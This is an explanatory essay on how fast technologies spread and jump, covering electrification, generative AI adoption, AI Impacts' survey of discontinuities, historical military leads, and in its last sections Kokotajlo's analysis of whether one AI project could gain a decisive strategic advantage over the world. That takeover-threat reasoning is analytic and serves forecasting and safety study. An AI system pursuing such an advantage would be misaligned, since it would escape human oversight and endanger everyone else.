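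Rapid improvement can itself delay the adoption of a technology, because a buyer who expects a much better version in three years may do well to keep the old machine until then. Atkeson and Kehoe cite the historian Nathan Rosenberg for this argument.

### Diffusion and national power

If the gains come from wide use, the country that invents a technology may not benefit most from it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In his account, the countries that pulled ahead over the long run spread general-purpose technologies through the most industries by training large numbers of ordinary engineers. He opposes the view that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industry of its time and collecting the profits.

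In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the United States' wide use of machine tools and its many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding argues this was because computers spread further through the American economy.

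Ding's earlier work with Allan Dafoe adds a condition. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, rate how much a technology deserves a government's attention with a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Externality here means benefits or risks that the firms or armed forces involved would not take into account on their own, such as a railway's benefits to factories along its route. Nationalization means how far those effects stay within one country relative to its rivals. Because the terms multiply, a technology whose benefits pass freely to rivals scores close to zero, however important it is. The complementary changes that make a technology slow to absorb can also make the resulting advantage slow to copy, because a generation of factory architects and electrical engineers is much harder to move abroad than a motor.

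Ding's historical evidence is a few industrial revolutions, and the countries involved also differed in other ways. General-purpose technologies are also easier to identify in hindsight. David and Wright complain that economists' lists of them have grown so long that history may not have had room for so many revolutions. Ding's claim is about economic strength over decades, so the conquest of Peru and the atomic monopoly do not contradict it.

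### The test from generative AI

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, spread much faster than motors or personal computers. About 40 per cent of American adults had used it by August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) discuss in *AI as Normal Technology*. Personal computers had reached about 20 per cent three years after they came on the mass market. WIPO's *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?* lists reasons why digital technologies spread quickly, including that they don't require wiring every building and that smartphones soon become cheap. Those phones and connections were an overhang, already in place when chatbots arrived, so a chatbot could reach people on the day of its release.

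AI's effect on output was much smaller. Most people in the 2024 survey used the tools infrequently, so AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all hours worked. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity rose by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the comparison with personal computers ignores how much a computer cost and how many hours people spent using one.

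Figures from the following eighteen months also suggest slow absorption. In early 2026 Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* reported that 80 per cent of firms in a large survey saw no effect of AI on their productivity or employment. In the last quarter of 2025, 38 per cent of employees told the polling company Gallup that their workplace had integrated AI, almost unchanged from the quarter before. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which sells AI products, called the pace "sort of surprisingly slow". But models have improved a great deal since then, and these answers may already be out of date.

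On this evidence, the slow-absorption thesis is wrong about first use but was right about output, at least until early 2026. A 40 per cent rate of use is as poor a measure of changes in production as a count of motors would have been in 1910. The gains may also come much sooner than they did with electricity, and surveys of firms three years after a product's launch could not have ruled that out.

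### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor put absorption at the centre of their general view of AI. They call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that this does not mean mundane or predictable. They separate the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Their median expectation is that the economic effects would take decades even if inventions came very quickly, but they give no probabilities.

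Kapoor and Narayanan's latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), concedes more than their earlier work to people who expect rapid change. The three call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI that automates AI research. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They sort opinion by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles seriously. In their view, many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, while people who want to protect existing professions take only the obstacles seriously. They place themselves among the few who take both seriously.

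In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues also ask how regulators could make testing faster, which implies that the lag can be shortened. Several coronavirus vaccines were approved about a year after the virus's genome was published, because governments paid for factories before the trials had finished and regulators examined results as they came in. The lag therefore depends partly on how urgently people want the result, and the history of factories in peacetime may overstate it for a technology that governments regard as urgent.

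### How many changes, and who makes them

Technologies that were absorbed slowly differ from those absorbed quickly mostly in how many complementary changes they needed. The Atlantic cable of 1866 needed almost none, since telegraph offices were already working at both ends. The electric factory needed new buildings, new layouts, cheap power from large networks and people who knew how to design all of it.

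The number matters less if the changes can happen at the same time. Suppose a technology needs five of them, each taking eight years on average. One after another, they take 40 years. If all five start at once and their timing is random and independent (with exponentially distributed waits), the technology has to wait only for the slowest, which takes on average

8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 18 years

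The figures are invented, but they illustrate why it matters who makes the changes. The Manhattan Project needed enormous new factories, a new bomb design, modified aircraft and trained crews. One government controlled all of this work and began building the factories before the bomb design was settled, and the project took about three years. No one had such control over American industry in 1900. Manufacturers had little reason to build for electric power while it was expensive, and utilities could make it cheap only by selling a great deal of it.

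| Technology | Other changes needed | Who had to make them | Time to a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Almost none | One company | A day |
| Atomic bomb | Many | One government | About 3 years |
| Computers in business | Many | Most firms | About 25 years |
| Electric motors in factories | Many | Manufacturers, utilities, regulators | About 40 years |

Different users can absorb the same technology at different speeds. Steelworks took up cheap aluminium decades before aircraft makers did. Large laboratories could switch to new DNA sequencing machines quickly because they could make the decision themselves, whereas in medicine the change also depended on doctors, record-keepers and whoever paid for treatment.

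## How often technologies jump

Single examples cannot show how often technologies jump, because the atomic bomb suggests sudden leaps and the electric motor suggests gradual progress. Measuring this requires a base rate, the frequency of jumps across a broad class of technologies, which can also serve as a starting estimate for a new case. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts measured 38 trends and found a very large and clear jump in 32 per cent of them. In *Added techprior database* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere judged 50 technologies one by one and estimated that about 10 per cent of technologies ever make such a jump. Much of the difference comes from how AI Impacts and Sempere chose their cases.

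### Choosing the trends

AI Impacts asked for examples of sudden progress on Facebook and Quora, and searched the web for pictures of abrupt graphs. It also offered $50 to $500 for strong historical cases, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. It collected around ninety suggestions, including inventions such as the cotton gin and trends such as the height of buildings.

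AI Impacts then looked for records of progress on a suitable metric in each case. The researchers left out many suggestions for lack of data, and by the end of 2019 they had yet to examine or finish about fifty others. The finished cases covered 21 areas and 38 trends.

| | Ten years or more | A hundred years or more | Robust, ten years or more | Robust, a hundred years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
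| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

One event can appear in several trends. Alcock and Brown's flight broke the Atlantic records for both passengers and military payloads, since the same aircraft could have carried a bomb. The 14 discontinuities in the last column came from ten events, listed in AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014).

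| Year | Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First Atlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second Atlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop Atlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
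| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | More than 100 |
| 1945 | Atomic bomb | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The oldest case is the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, which was 62.5 metres high. Before it, the tallest structures had taken about seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. If that growth was exponential, reaching the pyramid's height at the same pace would have taken more than eleven thousand years. Within about a century the Egyptians had reached 146.5 metres, and nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

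The Paris Gun was a German cannon that shelled Paris from 75 miles away. The Germans dismantled their guns before the Allies could inspect one, but the range gives a fair idea of how high the shells went. Ignoring air resistance, a shell fired at angle θ that lands a distance R away rises to (R tan θ) ÷ 4, which is 19 miles at 45 degrees and more at steeper angles. AI Impacts estimates about 25 miles. The gun was a poor weapon because it could hit nothing smaller than a city and its barrel wore out quickly. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, suspects that engineers could have built one earlier, and that nobody thought it worthwhile until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians.

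The George Washington Bridge, between New York and New Jersey, had a span nearly twice as long as any earlier bridge's. Its designers used a new theory that let them leave out the usual stiffening trusses, and the crossing was valuable enough to justify the expense.

AI Impacts leaves the Eiffel Tower of 1889 off its list of ten robust discontinuities, although it puts the tower about ten thousand years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built. Builders had raised the record by less than 20 per cent in over four thousand years, so the trend was even flatter than the one that made the early cotton gins look so advanced. Measured against the tallest structures standing at the time, the tower was 54 years ahead. Grace expects further work to change some details, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three events.

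### What 32 per cent measures

The researchers were looking for technologies that had jumped, so AI Impacts treats 32 per cent as a loose upper bound for trends in general. The true rate could be much lower. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trends contain a large robust discontinuity, and people nominate 25 of those 50 and 53 of the other 950. Then 25 of the 78 nominated trends, or 32 per cent, contain a discontinuity, though the true rate is 5 per cent. A reader raised a similar objection to the later study by Korzekwa, which took many of its examples from the same pool.

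The real bias may be smaller, because the people making suggestions were not especially good at spotting jumps. Breech-loading rifles, for example, turned out to fire no faster than some other guns of their time. The researchers also found many discontinuities where they were not particularly looking for them. They examined some trends over short periods, so they may have missed jumps outside those years. AI Impacts had earlier called the base rate of large jumps extremely low. After the survey, Grace wrote that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

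A trend can cover thousands of years, so the chance that it ever contains a jump is a poor guide to the next decade. The average trend had 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, or one in 1,000 years. When AI Impacts pooled the years of every trend, the rate was only about 0.02 per cent a year, or one in 5,000 years. Pooling gives longer trends more weight, whereas the average counts every trend equally. If one trend lasts 100 years and jumps once, and another lasts 9,900 years and never jumps, their average rate is 0.5 per cent a year but their pooled rate is 0.01 per cent. Thousands of ancient years with poor data lower the pooled rate, so the average is probably the better guide to modern technology.

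The survey's best measure of lumpiness is the share of progress that came from jumps. On average, large robust discontinuities made up 1.4 per cent of the new data points in a trend and 14 per cent of its total progress. In trends with at least one such discontinuity, they made up 38 per cent of total progress. Selection inflates these figures too, because people picked the trends for their jumps. Even so, across all the trends, about six-sevenths of progress came in smaller steps or in jumps too unclear to count as robust.

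A jump of a given size equals fewer years of progress in a field that is already improving quickly, as with DNA sequencing. A metric that doubles every two years would have to improve about a quadrillionfold at once to gain a century of progress. This may partly explain why seven of the nine robust events since 1900, counting the smaller ones, happened by 1960.

### Features and overall performance

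AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how closely they matched what people wanted from the technology. A feature, such as a ship's size, is a good quality that is not the main point. A performance measure, such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day, is closer to the technology's purpose.

| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with at least one | Trends with a large one |
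|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature, such as ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 81% | 69% |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 50% | 38% |
| Product performance, such as cotton ginned a day | 6 | 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| Others, such as total books produced | 8 | 0.6 | 13% | 13% |

The likely reason is that one determined builder can push a single feature far ahead by sacrificing everything else, as with the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun. This is much harder to do with overall performance, because the sacrifices lower it. Grace also suggests that metrics improve more smoothly when people work harder on them. This may apply here too, but AI Impacts lists it as a question it has not tested.

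Syphilis treatment shows that overall measures can improve smoothly despite a famous breakthrough. AI Impacts found that penicillin produced no jump in American cases or deaths equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Doctors already had an effective drug, which had recently replaced mercury but was horrible to take. Penicillin was far easier on patients but apparently not much more effective if they took the full course. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use.

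The figure of 4.6 discontinuities per product feature exaggerates the contrast, though. Four of the trends measure the height of structures in slightly different ways, and each has between five and eight discontinuities. Together with ships, bridges and Atlantic crossings, they account for at least 60 of the 73 discontinuities in the first row. The shares of trends are less sensitive to this, but they are based on sixteen trends in one group and six in the other.

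### Jumps and faster growth

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. So at least 14 of the 20 trends with a discontinuity had such a change, compared with at most one of the 18 without. When the British Fairey Delta 2 put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its previous trend in 1956, the record's average growth rose from 16 to 129 miles an hour per year.

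If this link is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming. Grace describes it as a quick observation that needs checking, and the method probably creates some of it. Suppose a metric has been growing by 1 per cent a year and switches to 15 per cent, and the next record comes two years later. The gain equals 28 years of the old growth, so the record counts as a discontinuity of 26 years, although only the growth rate jumped. This makes the result less surprising, but it is still just as useful to forecasters, who mostly want to know whether the old trend still holds. The pyramids are an exception, because a century of very fast growth was followed by nearly four thousand years of none.

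### Sempere's fifty technologies

Sempere wanted a list that had not been compiled with jumps in mind, so he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, including nuclear weapons, condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. Relying mostly on each technology's Wikipedia article, he judged whether it had plausibly made a jump and how big. He did not need a data series, so he could include technologies that AI Impacts would have had to drop.

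| Judgment | Technologies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Big jump | 12 | Aviation, aluminium, printing, radar |
| Medium jump | 9 | Glass, rail transport, steam engines |
| Small jump | 11 | Bicycles, candles, submarines |
| Probably none | 18 | Ceramics, photography, telephones |

Twelve out of 50 is 24 per cent. Sempere assumed that about a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large robust discontinuity, which leaves four out of 50, or 8 per cent. He rounded this to about 10 per cent.

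To estimate a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology had existed before its first big jump, counting from 1750 for the older ones. He left out printing, whose jump came in about 1450. The other eleven waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which suggests about a 1 per cent chance each year for a technology that ever jumps. Multiplying by 10 per cent gives about 0.1 per cent a year for any technology. This matches AI Impacts' average, but partly by luck. Among AI Impacts' trends with at least one large robust discontinuity, the rate was 0.2 per cent a year, a fifth of Sempere's figure, probably because some of those trends go back thousands of years.

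Sempere acknowledged in his notes that his judgments were rough. He described the fields of both chromatography and bladed weapons as "pretty unknown to me". Readers also disputed several of the twelve big jumps. He had explained printing as an overhang, in which Europeans applied a Chinese method to a much simpler script. One reader answered that European printers almost certainly had no contact with Chinese ones, and Sempere marked his explanation as probably wrong. He chose the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, but another reader pointed out that computing power per dollar improved at about the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. He also counted the petroleum boom that began around 1850, but that was a jump in use, and heating or lighting a home may not have suddenly become much cheaper.

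A member of AI Impacts' staff replied that the two studies covered different stages of one filter. AI Impacts began with technologies that someone had suggested, kept those that still looked promising after a little research, and gathered data on them to find which had large, robust jumps. Its 32 per cent is the share of promising cases that had such jumps. Sempere's 24 per cent is roughly the share of all technologies that would have looked promising. Eight of his 50 were also in AI Impacts' survey. He had rated seven of them big, and AI Impacts had found large, robust discontinuities in three of those seven, or 43 per cent, so his assumption of a third may be slightly low.

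The same person raised a stronger objection in the opposite direction. Some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, are broad fields containing many technologies. Most broad fields could contain a jump somewhere even if jumps were very rare, so the rate for a single technology should be substantially lower. Sempere checked this by dividing his list into broad and narrow entries. Big jumps occurred in 24 per cent of each group (five of 21 broad entries and seven of 29 narrow ones). Medium jumps were more common in the broad fields, which partly supports the objection.

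Sempere thought that AI Impacts' robustness test removed too many real jumps because the records of them were poor, and gave the fall in book prices after the printing press as an example. Even if every judgment behind his own figure was right, four cases out of a random 50 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 19 per cent.

### The evidence for small steps

Robin Hanson thinks innovation is mostly small advances. In his interview with AI Impacts, he supported this with a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small part of total progress. He was recalling the record from memory, so it is only an illustration. He also argued that big ideas usually need many small matching ones before they work, which smooths the overall pace.

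Hanson's more systematic evidence comes from citations. Most academic papers receive few, and the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total. Once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year, the distribution looks much the same in almost every field. Hanson reasons that if some fields advanced in larger lumps than others, their citations would be more concentrated.

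The number of citations per paper is roughly lognormally distributed, which means its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.1, which is about right for citations, the top 1 per cent of papers receive about 11 per cent of citations and the top 10 per cent receive about 43 per cent. The top 1.4 per cent receive about 14 per cent, very close to the share of progress that AI Impacts found in 1.4 per cent of its data points. The match is partly a coincidence, since AI Impacts chose its trends for their jumps. Still, Hanson and AI Impacts seem to disagree less about the facts than their emphasis suggests. In both sets of figures, a large step equals about ten average ones, and large steps together make up a minority of the total.

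Hanson noticed that his test could mislead if researchers give the most citations to the best paper in their field, however large or small an advance it was. Citations would then look equally concentrated in every field, even if some fields moved in much bigger steps. He thought this unlikely and asked for evidence. He also argued that a single large advance, like a single large earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of how often such events happen.

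Patents are closer to technology than academic papers are. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, traced citations between patents to find those that broke with earlier work. Their best measure picks out patents that join separate lines of work and whose ideas survive in many later patents. In tests on simulated networks of 600 to 30,000 patents, each with one artificial breakthrough, it ranked that breakthrough in the top three 96 to 99 per cent of the time. It also did well at finding the real patents behind a magnetic sensor that transformed hard disks.

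Yet Park and Magee doubt that such breakthroughs cause jumps in performance. They cite studies in which performance in every field improved exponentially over the long run, and they argue that gaps in the data can look like jumps. A technology that improves by 30 per cent a year improves fivefold in about six years, so a historian with only two records, six years apart, could mistake this steady growth for a jump. On this view, an invention can break sharply with earlier knowledge while performance continues on its existing trend.

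Park and Magee's warning about missing data applies less to AI Impacts, which subtracts the years between two records before it counts a discontinuity. They also wrote that no known results demonstrated statistically reliable discontinuities in performance. That claim is too strong if it covers all technology, because no plausible trend in explosives leads to the atomic bomb. It is more convincing for the sort of field they study, such as LEDs and solar panels, where many firms are trying to improve the same measure at once.

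### Smooth in hindsight

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen thinks the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is almost useless, because a historian with enough archives, hindsight and variables to choose from can find something that rose smoothly before almost any upheaval. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve in early 2020, but cases that double every three days grow from a thousand to a million in a month, which is too fast for most governments. Gwern would rather ask whether a change came too quickly for the people it affected to make decisions about it. European ships improved over centuries, but this did not help the Aztecs, who had not seen it happen.

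Sempere replied that he had not gone looking for smooth curves. If he had explained away some jumps by accident, the true number was higher than the twelve he counted, and jumps were still not rare. For example, engineers improved radar through a series of versions during the Second World War, but he counted it as a jump because progress was so fast. German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it. He conceded that the complaint might apply to parts of AI Impacts' work, such as its treatment of printing. But AI Impacts still found discontinuities in more than half of the trends, so its method does not make everything look smooth.

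Gwern is right that the number of years a technology is ahead of trend is a poor measure of shock. The Pyramid of Djoser was more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but it posed no threat that anyone had to defend against. Neither survey recorded how much warning people had or how long they needed to respond, so a government cannot use the base rate from either one to estimate how often it will be caught unprepared.

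*Continuity Assumptions*, an essay about overseeing AI systems, argues that continuity can still matter because overseers who see a critical variable rising more and more steeply can slow down or stop, whereas they would have no chance to do so in a true jump. This only helps if they are tracking the right variable and can act faster than it changes. During the coronavirus pandemic, many countries tracked the right variable but could not act fast enough.

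### What a random sample would add

AI Impacts would like someone to study a more random sample of trends, which would turn its upper bound on how often technologies jump into an estimate. The researcher would need a full list of technologies to draw from, and would have to choose a metric for each one before looking at its history. Patents could supply the list. *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), a blog post, describes research that used patent citations to predict how fast technologies improve in many very narrow fields. It suggests testing the predictions by studying a random sample of those fields in detail, and the same data could show how often progress jumped.

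Using a random sample of trends to estimate how often technologies jump would take a lot of work. If ten of 200 randomly chosen trends had large robust discontinuities, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 3 to 9 per cent. AI Impacts did not attempt this, partly because good data are rare. Researchers would probably have to drop many of the trends they drew, and the ones with good records would tend to be recent and commercially important.

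AI Impacts also suggests recording the size of every step. If the sizes follow a recognisable distribution, researchers could use the many ordinary steps to estimate the chance of a very large one. This would work best where large steps come from the same kinds of improvement as small ones. A distribution fitted to the explosives of the thousand years before 1945 would have made the two-thousandfold step to nuclear weapons look practically impossible.

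## How long a lead lasts and what it can win

How long a technological lead lasts depends mostly on how rivals can respond, and the size of the jump is a poor guide. The atomic bomb was a much larger jump than precision weapons, but the American lead in the bomb lasted four years, while the lead in precision weapons lasted perhaps two decades.

Rivals can buy or capture an example of the technology and copy it, send spies for the plans, or hire people with the know-how, as the Hittites did with Mitanni's horse trainers. Sometimes they develop it independently, as Héroult did two months after Hall. A rival that cannot match a weapon may still find a cheap way to counter it, and rivals that are too weak separately can join forces.

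### Britain's export bans

For more than a century, Britain used laws to try to keep its industrial methods at home. An act of 1719 made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers. An artisan abroad who ignored an official warning to come home could lose his property and his rights as a British subject. Later acts banned the export of textile machinery and, by the 1780s, of plans and models.

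Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, in Derbyshire, in 1771. By 1784 Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, a German merchant, had a copy running near Düsseldorf. Samuel Slater, who had been apprenticed to Arkwright's former partner, sailed for New York in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had spinning machines working in Rhode Island, built largely from memory. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was making textile machines in what is now Belgium by 1799, and his son's works near Liège became one of the largest machine makers in Europe.

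Britain's lead in this kind of mill was therefore about 13 years over Germany and 19 over the United States. Customs officers could search ships for spinning frames, but thousands of workers knew how the machines worked and could take that knowledge abroad. The bans may have slowed the spread a little. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the one on exporting machinery in 1843, by which time British machine makers were complaining that the export ban cost them sales.

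One working mill in Rhode Island did not make the United States an industrial rival. Britain remained the world's leading cotton manufacturer for most of the nineteenth century because it had ports, coal, merchants and a very large trained workforce as well as the technology. Its advantage in output lasted several times as long as its secrets, which it kept for less than twenty years.

### HMS Dreadnought

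Britain's navy went through something similar in the next century, but much faster. According to *Lessons of the Dreadnought* (2006), Britain built the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in secret and at unprecedented speed, partly to show Germany how fast it could build. Workers laid the keel in October 1905 and the ship was at sea a year later, while most battleships took about three years. It carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships had four, and steam turbines made it about three knots faster. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) puts its firepower at two or three times that of an earlier battleship.

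HMS Dreadnought made every existing battleship obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. But other navies were close behind. The American Congress had already authorised two battleships armed on the same principle in March 1905, and Japan began one that May, though it finished the ship with a mixture of guns. By building Dreadnought, Britain gave up a lead it probably could not have kept for long and gained a short one in the new type of ship.

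Germany commissioned its first all-big-gun battleship, or dreadnought, in October 1909. Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany took three to five years to match the British design, even though its own leaders hindered the work. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, feared that bigger ships would cost too much and break up his support in parliament. His navy ignored intelligence about the British ship and obstructed research on turbines. German yards had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but were still drawing obsolete designs in late 1905.

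The Germans caught up quickly because most of what they needed already existed in civilian industry. By 1911 German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp stopped about as much as eight inches of an older British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, by the count Gilli and Gilli use, 2.45 per cent of British heavy shells and 2.3 per cent of German ones hit their targets. The similar hit rates are only rough evidence of equal technology, since hits also depend on training, range and light.

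Germany built dreadnoughts as good as Britain's but never as many. At Jutland, Britain had 28 and Germany had 16, so Britain kept its lead by building more ships even after it had lost its lead in design. France also helped by concentrating its fleet in the Mediterranean under an understanding reached in 1912, which let Britain keep more of its battleships in the North Sea.

Counter-measures limited what all these ships could do. In October 1914 a German mine sank HMS *Audacious*, a dreadnought barely a year old, and the fear of mines and torpedoes kept both fleets in harbour for most of the war. But German mines could not lift the British blockade. As Gilli and Gilli point out, a counter-measure only cancels an advantage, and a country that wants the same ability has to build the weapon itself.

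### Money, organisation and know-how

Most navies never had a dreadnought, although the design was no secret after 1906. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains the spread of military innovations by their cost per unit and how much armed forces must reorganise to use them. Dreadnoughts were expensive, but officers and crews could use them much as they had used older battleships, so rich navies adopted them within a few years and poor ones could not.

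Aircraft carriers required money and reorganisation. A navy had to train pilots and deck crews, rethink its tactics and promote officers who believed in aircraft over battleships. Only a few navies ever mastered them. Britain built the first ship with a full-length flight deck but did not become the best at using carriers. Suicide bombing needs hardly any money, but some older armed groups with settled habits, such as the Provisional IRA, never took it up. If Horowitz is right, the inventor of a weapon that demands reorganisation should worry less about spies than about a newcomer with money and few settled habits.

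Horowitz treats the hardware itself as fairly easy to copy. Gilli and Gilli think this stopped being true as weapons became more complex. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, and one of the 2010s has about 300,000. Tiny errors also matter, since three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's protection from radar.

Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such errors is tacit, meaning that people gain it through practice and cannot fully write it down. Stolen drawings omit much of what the engineers know. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. When the United States tried to remake a nuclear warhead material it had used in the 1980s, most of the staff who understood it had gone, and the work took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

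The main modern example is the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from American defence computers, including stealth fighter designs, and China also had help from Russian engineers and wreckage from a stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999. Copying still saved China very little time. Its equivalent, the J-20, took about twenty years to develop, roughly as long as the F-22, and entered service in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged it clearly inferior to the F-22, especially in its engines. A J-20 cost an estimated $100 million to $120 million, 16 to 30 per cent less than the $143 million for an F-22.

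Some of the contrast with 1909 may come from the choice of cases. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) reports the political scientist Robert Farley's objection that *Dreadnought*, unlike the F-22, rearranged existing technologies. *Dreadnought*'s rivals already had most of those technologies. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) adds that many of the weapons governments worry about, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master than stealth jets. So the argument is strongest for the most complex machines.

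Even there, China eventually built a rival, the J-20. It has since built more of them than the United States built F-22s, and in December 2024 it flew prototypes of newer combat aircraft. Gilli and Gilli claimed only that China could not catch up cheaply or quickly, and twelve years is a long lead compared with the three that Britain had with its battleship.

### Thirty years ahead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used the industrial era to estimate how long a lead someone would need to take over the world. He was arguing with people who expect AI to speed up progress smoothly and in many places at once, so that no single project gets far enough ahead. He accepted their premise of something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per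 cent or more.

He starts from the claim that military technology changed so fast after about 1700 that, on several occasions, the strongest state could have beaten the whole world of thirty years earlier. He borrowed the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means winning about nine games in ten, and guessed that Germany in 1939 was 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. No state ever got thirty years ahead of its contemporaries, so nobody could test this. But if a thirty-year lead would have been enough then, three years would be enough with technology advancing ten times as fast, and under four months with it advancing a hundred times as fast. The AI company Anthropic has argued that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which falls between those two figures.

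Kokotajlo thought such leads could survive because secrets would not leak 10 or 100 times faster just because research sped up that much. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States. Britain could not keep its machinery secret for thirty years, but a whole economy leaks far more than one laboratory, and the laboratory would need to protect its secrets for only a few years.

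Both the thirty years and the arithmetic need some care. A reader objected that the Germany of 1939, transported to 1910, would soon have run out of fuel because the oil supplies its army depended on did not yet exist. Kokotajlo granted this might be right. The same reader mentioned Afghanistan, where American forces in 2001 faced an enemy armed largely with weapons left over from the Soviet war of the 1980s. The Americans drove the Taliban from power in about two months, but the Taliban retook the country twenty years later.

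Kokotajlo also imagined a project whose lead shrinks to six months because of leaks, and compared this to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But by his multipliers of 10 to 100, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial era for six months to equal the thirty years he thinks a conqueror needs.

### Years and ideas

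A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake in his argument. He had mixed up two ways of measuring a lead: the time a rival needs to catch up, and the number of ideas that only the leader has. When everyone speeds up, a rival needs less time to catch up with a leader who has the same number of such ideas.

Suppose a project has ten ideas that nobody else has. It is a year ahead if the world finds ten new ideas a year, but only about five weeks ahead if the world finds a hundred. The lead in years shrinks tenfold, the same factor by which Kokotajlo had expected the necessary lead to shrink.

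A thirty-year lead at ten ideas a year and a three-year lead at a hundred ideas a year both amount to 300 ideas, so a project with ten private ideas is 290 short in either case. To keep a three-year lead while progress accelerates, the project would have to hoard ideas ten or a hundred times faster than before. Kokotajlo thought this almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century.

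His point about leaks still holds, and it may matter more than his others. Suppose a project makes a tenth of the world's discoveries, its rivals publish everything, and each of its secrets leaks after two years, however fast research is going. Its stock of secrets is two years of its own discoveries, so the stock grows as research speeds up.

| Ideas the world finds in a year | Lead equal to 300 ideas | What ten private ideas are worth | Secrets held by a project with a tenth of research |
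|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 years | 1 year | 2 |
| 100 | 3 years | 5 weeks | 20 |
| 1,000 | 4 months | 4 days | 200 |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a lead does not become decisive merely because everyone moves faster. It could become decisive if research sped up a great deal while secrets lasted as long as they do now. In the bottom row, a project with 30 per cent of the research would hold 600 secrets, twice what it needed, and Kokotajlo still thought that a 30 per cent share in one company would probably be enough. The leader's margin would be much smaller if rivals also kept their discoveries secret.

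### Companies and states

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo had started from, objected to the idea that a company could gain power by hoarding its technology. A company that refuses to sell its best technology gives up the income that would pay for more research, so competitors that do sell will overtake it. If it could buy more computing power than everyone else combined, it would already be a large part of the world economy. Another reader pointed out that a company might sell access to its technology while keeping the methods secret, as search engines do. That weakens Christiano's objection, though such a company still has to let customers see what its product can do.

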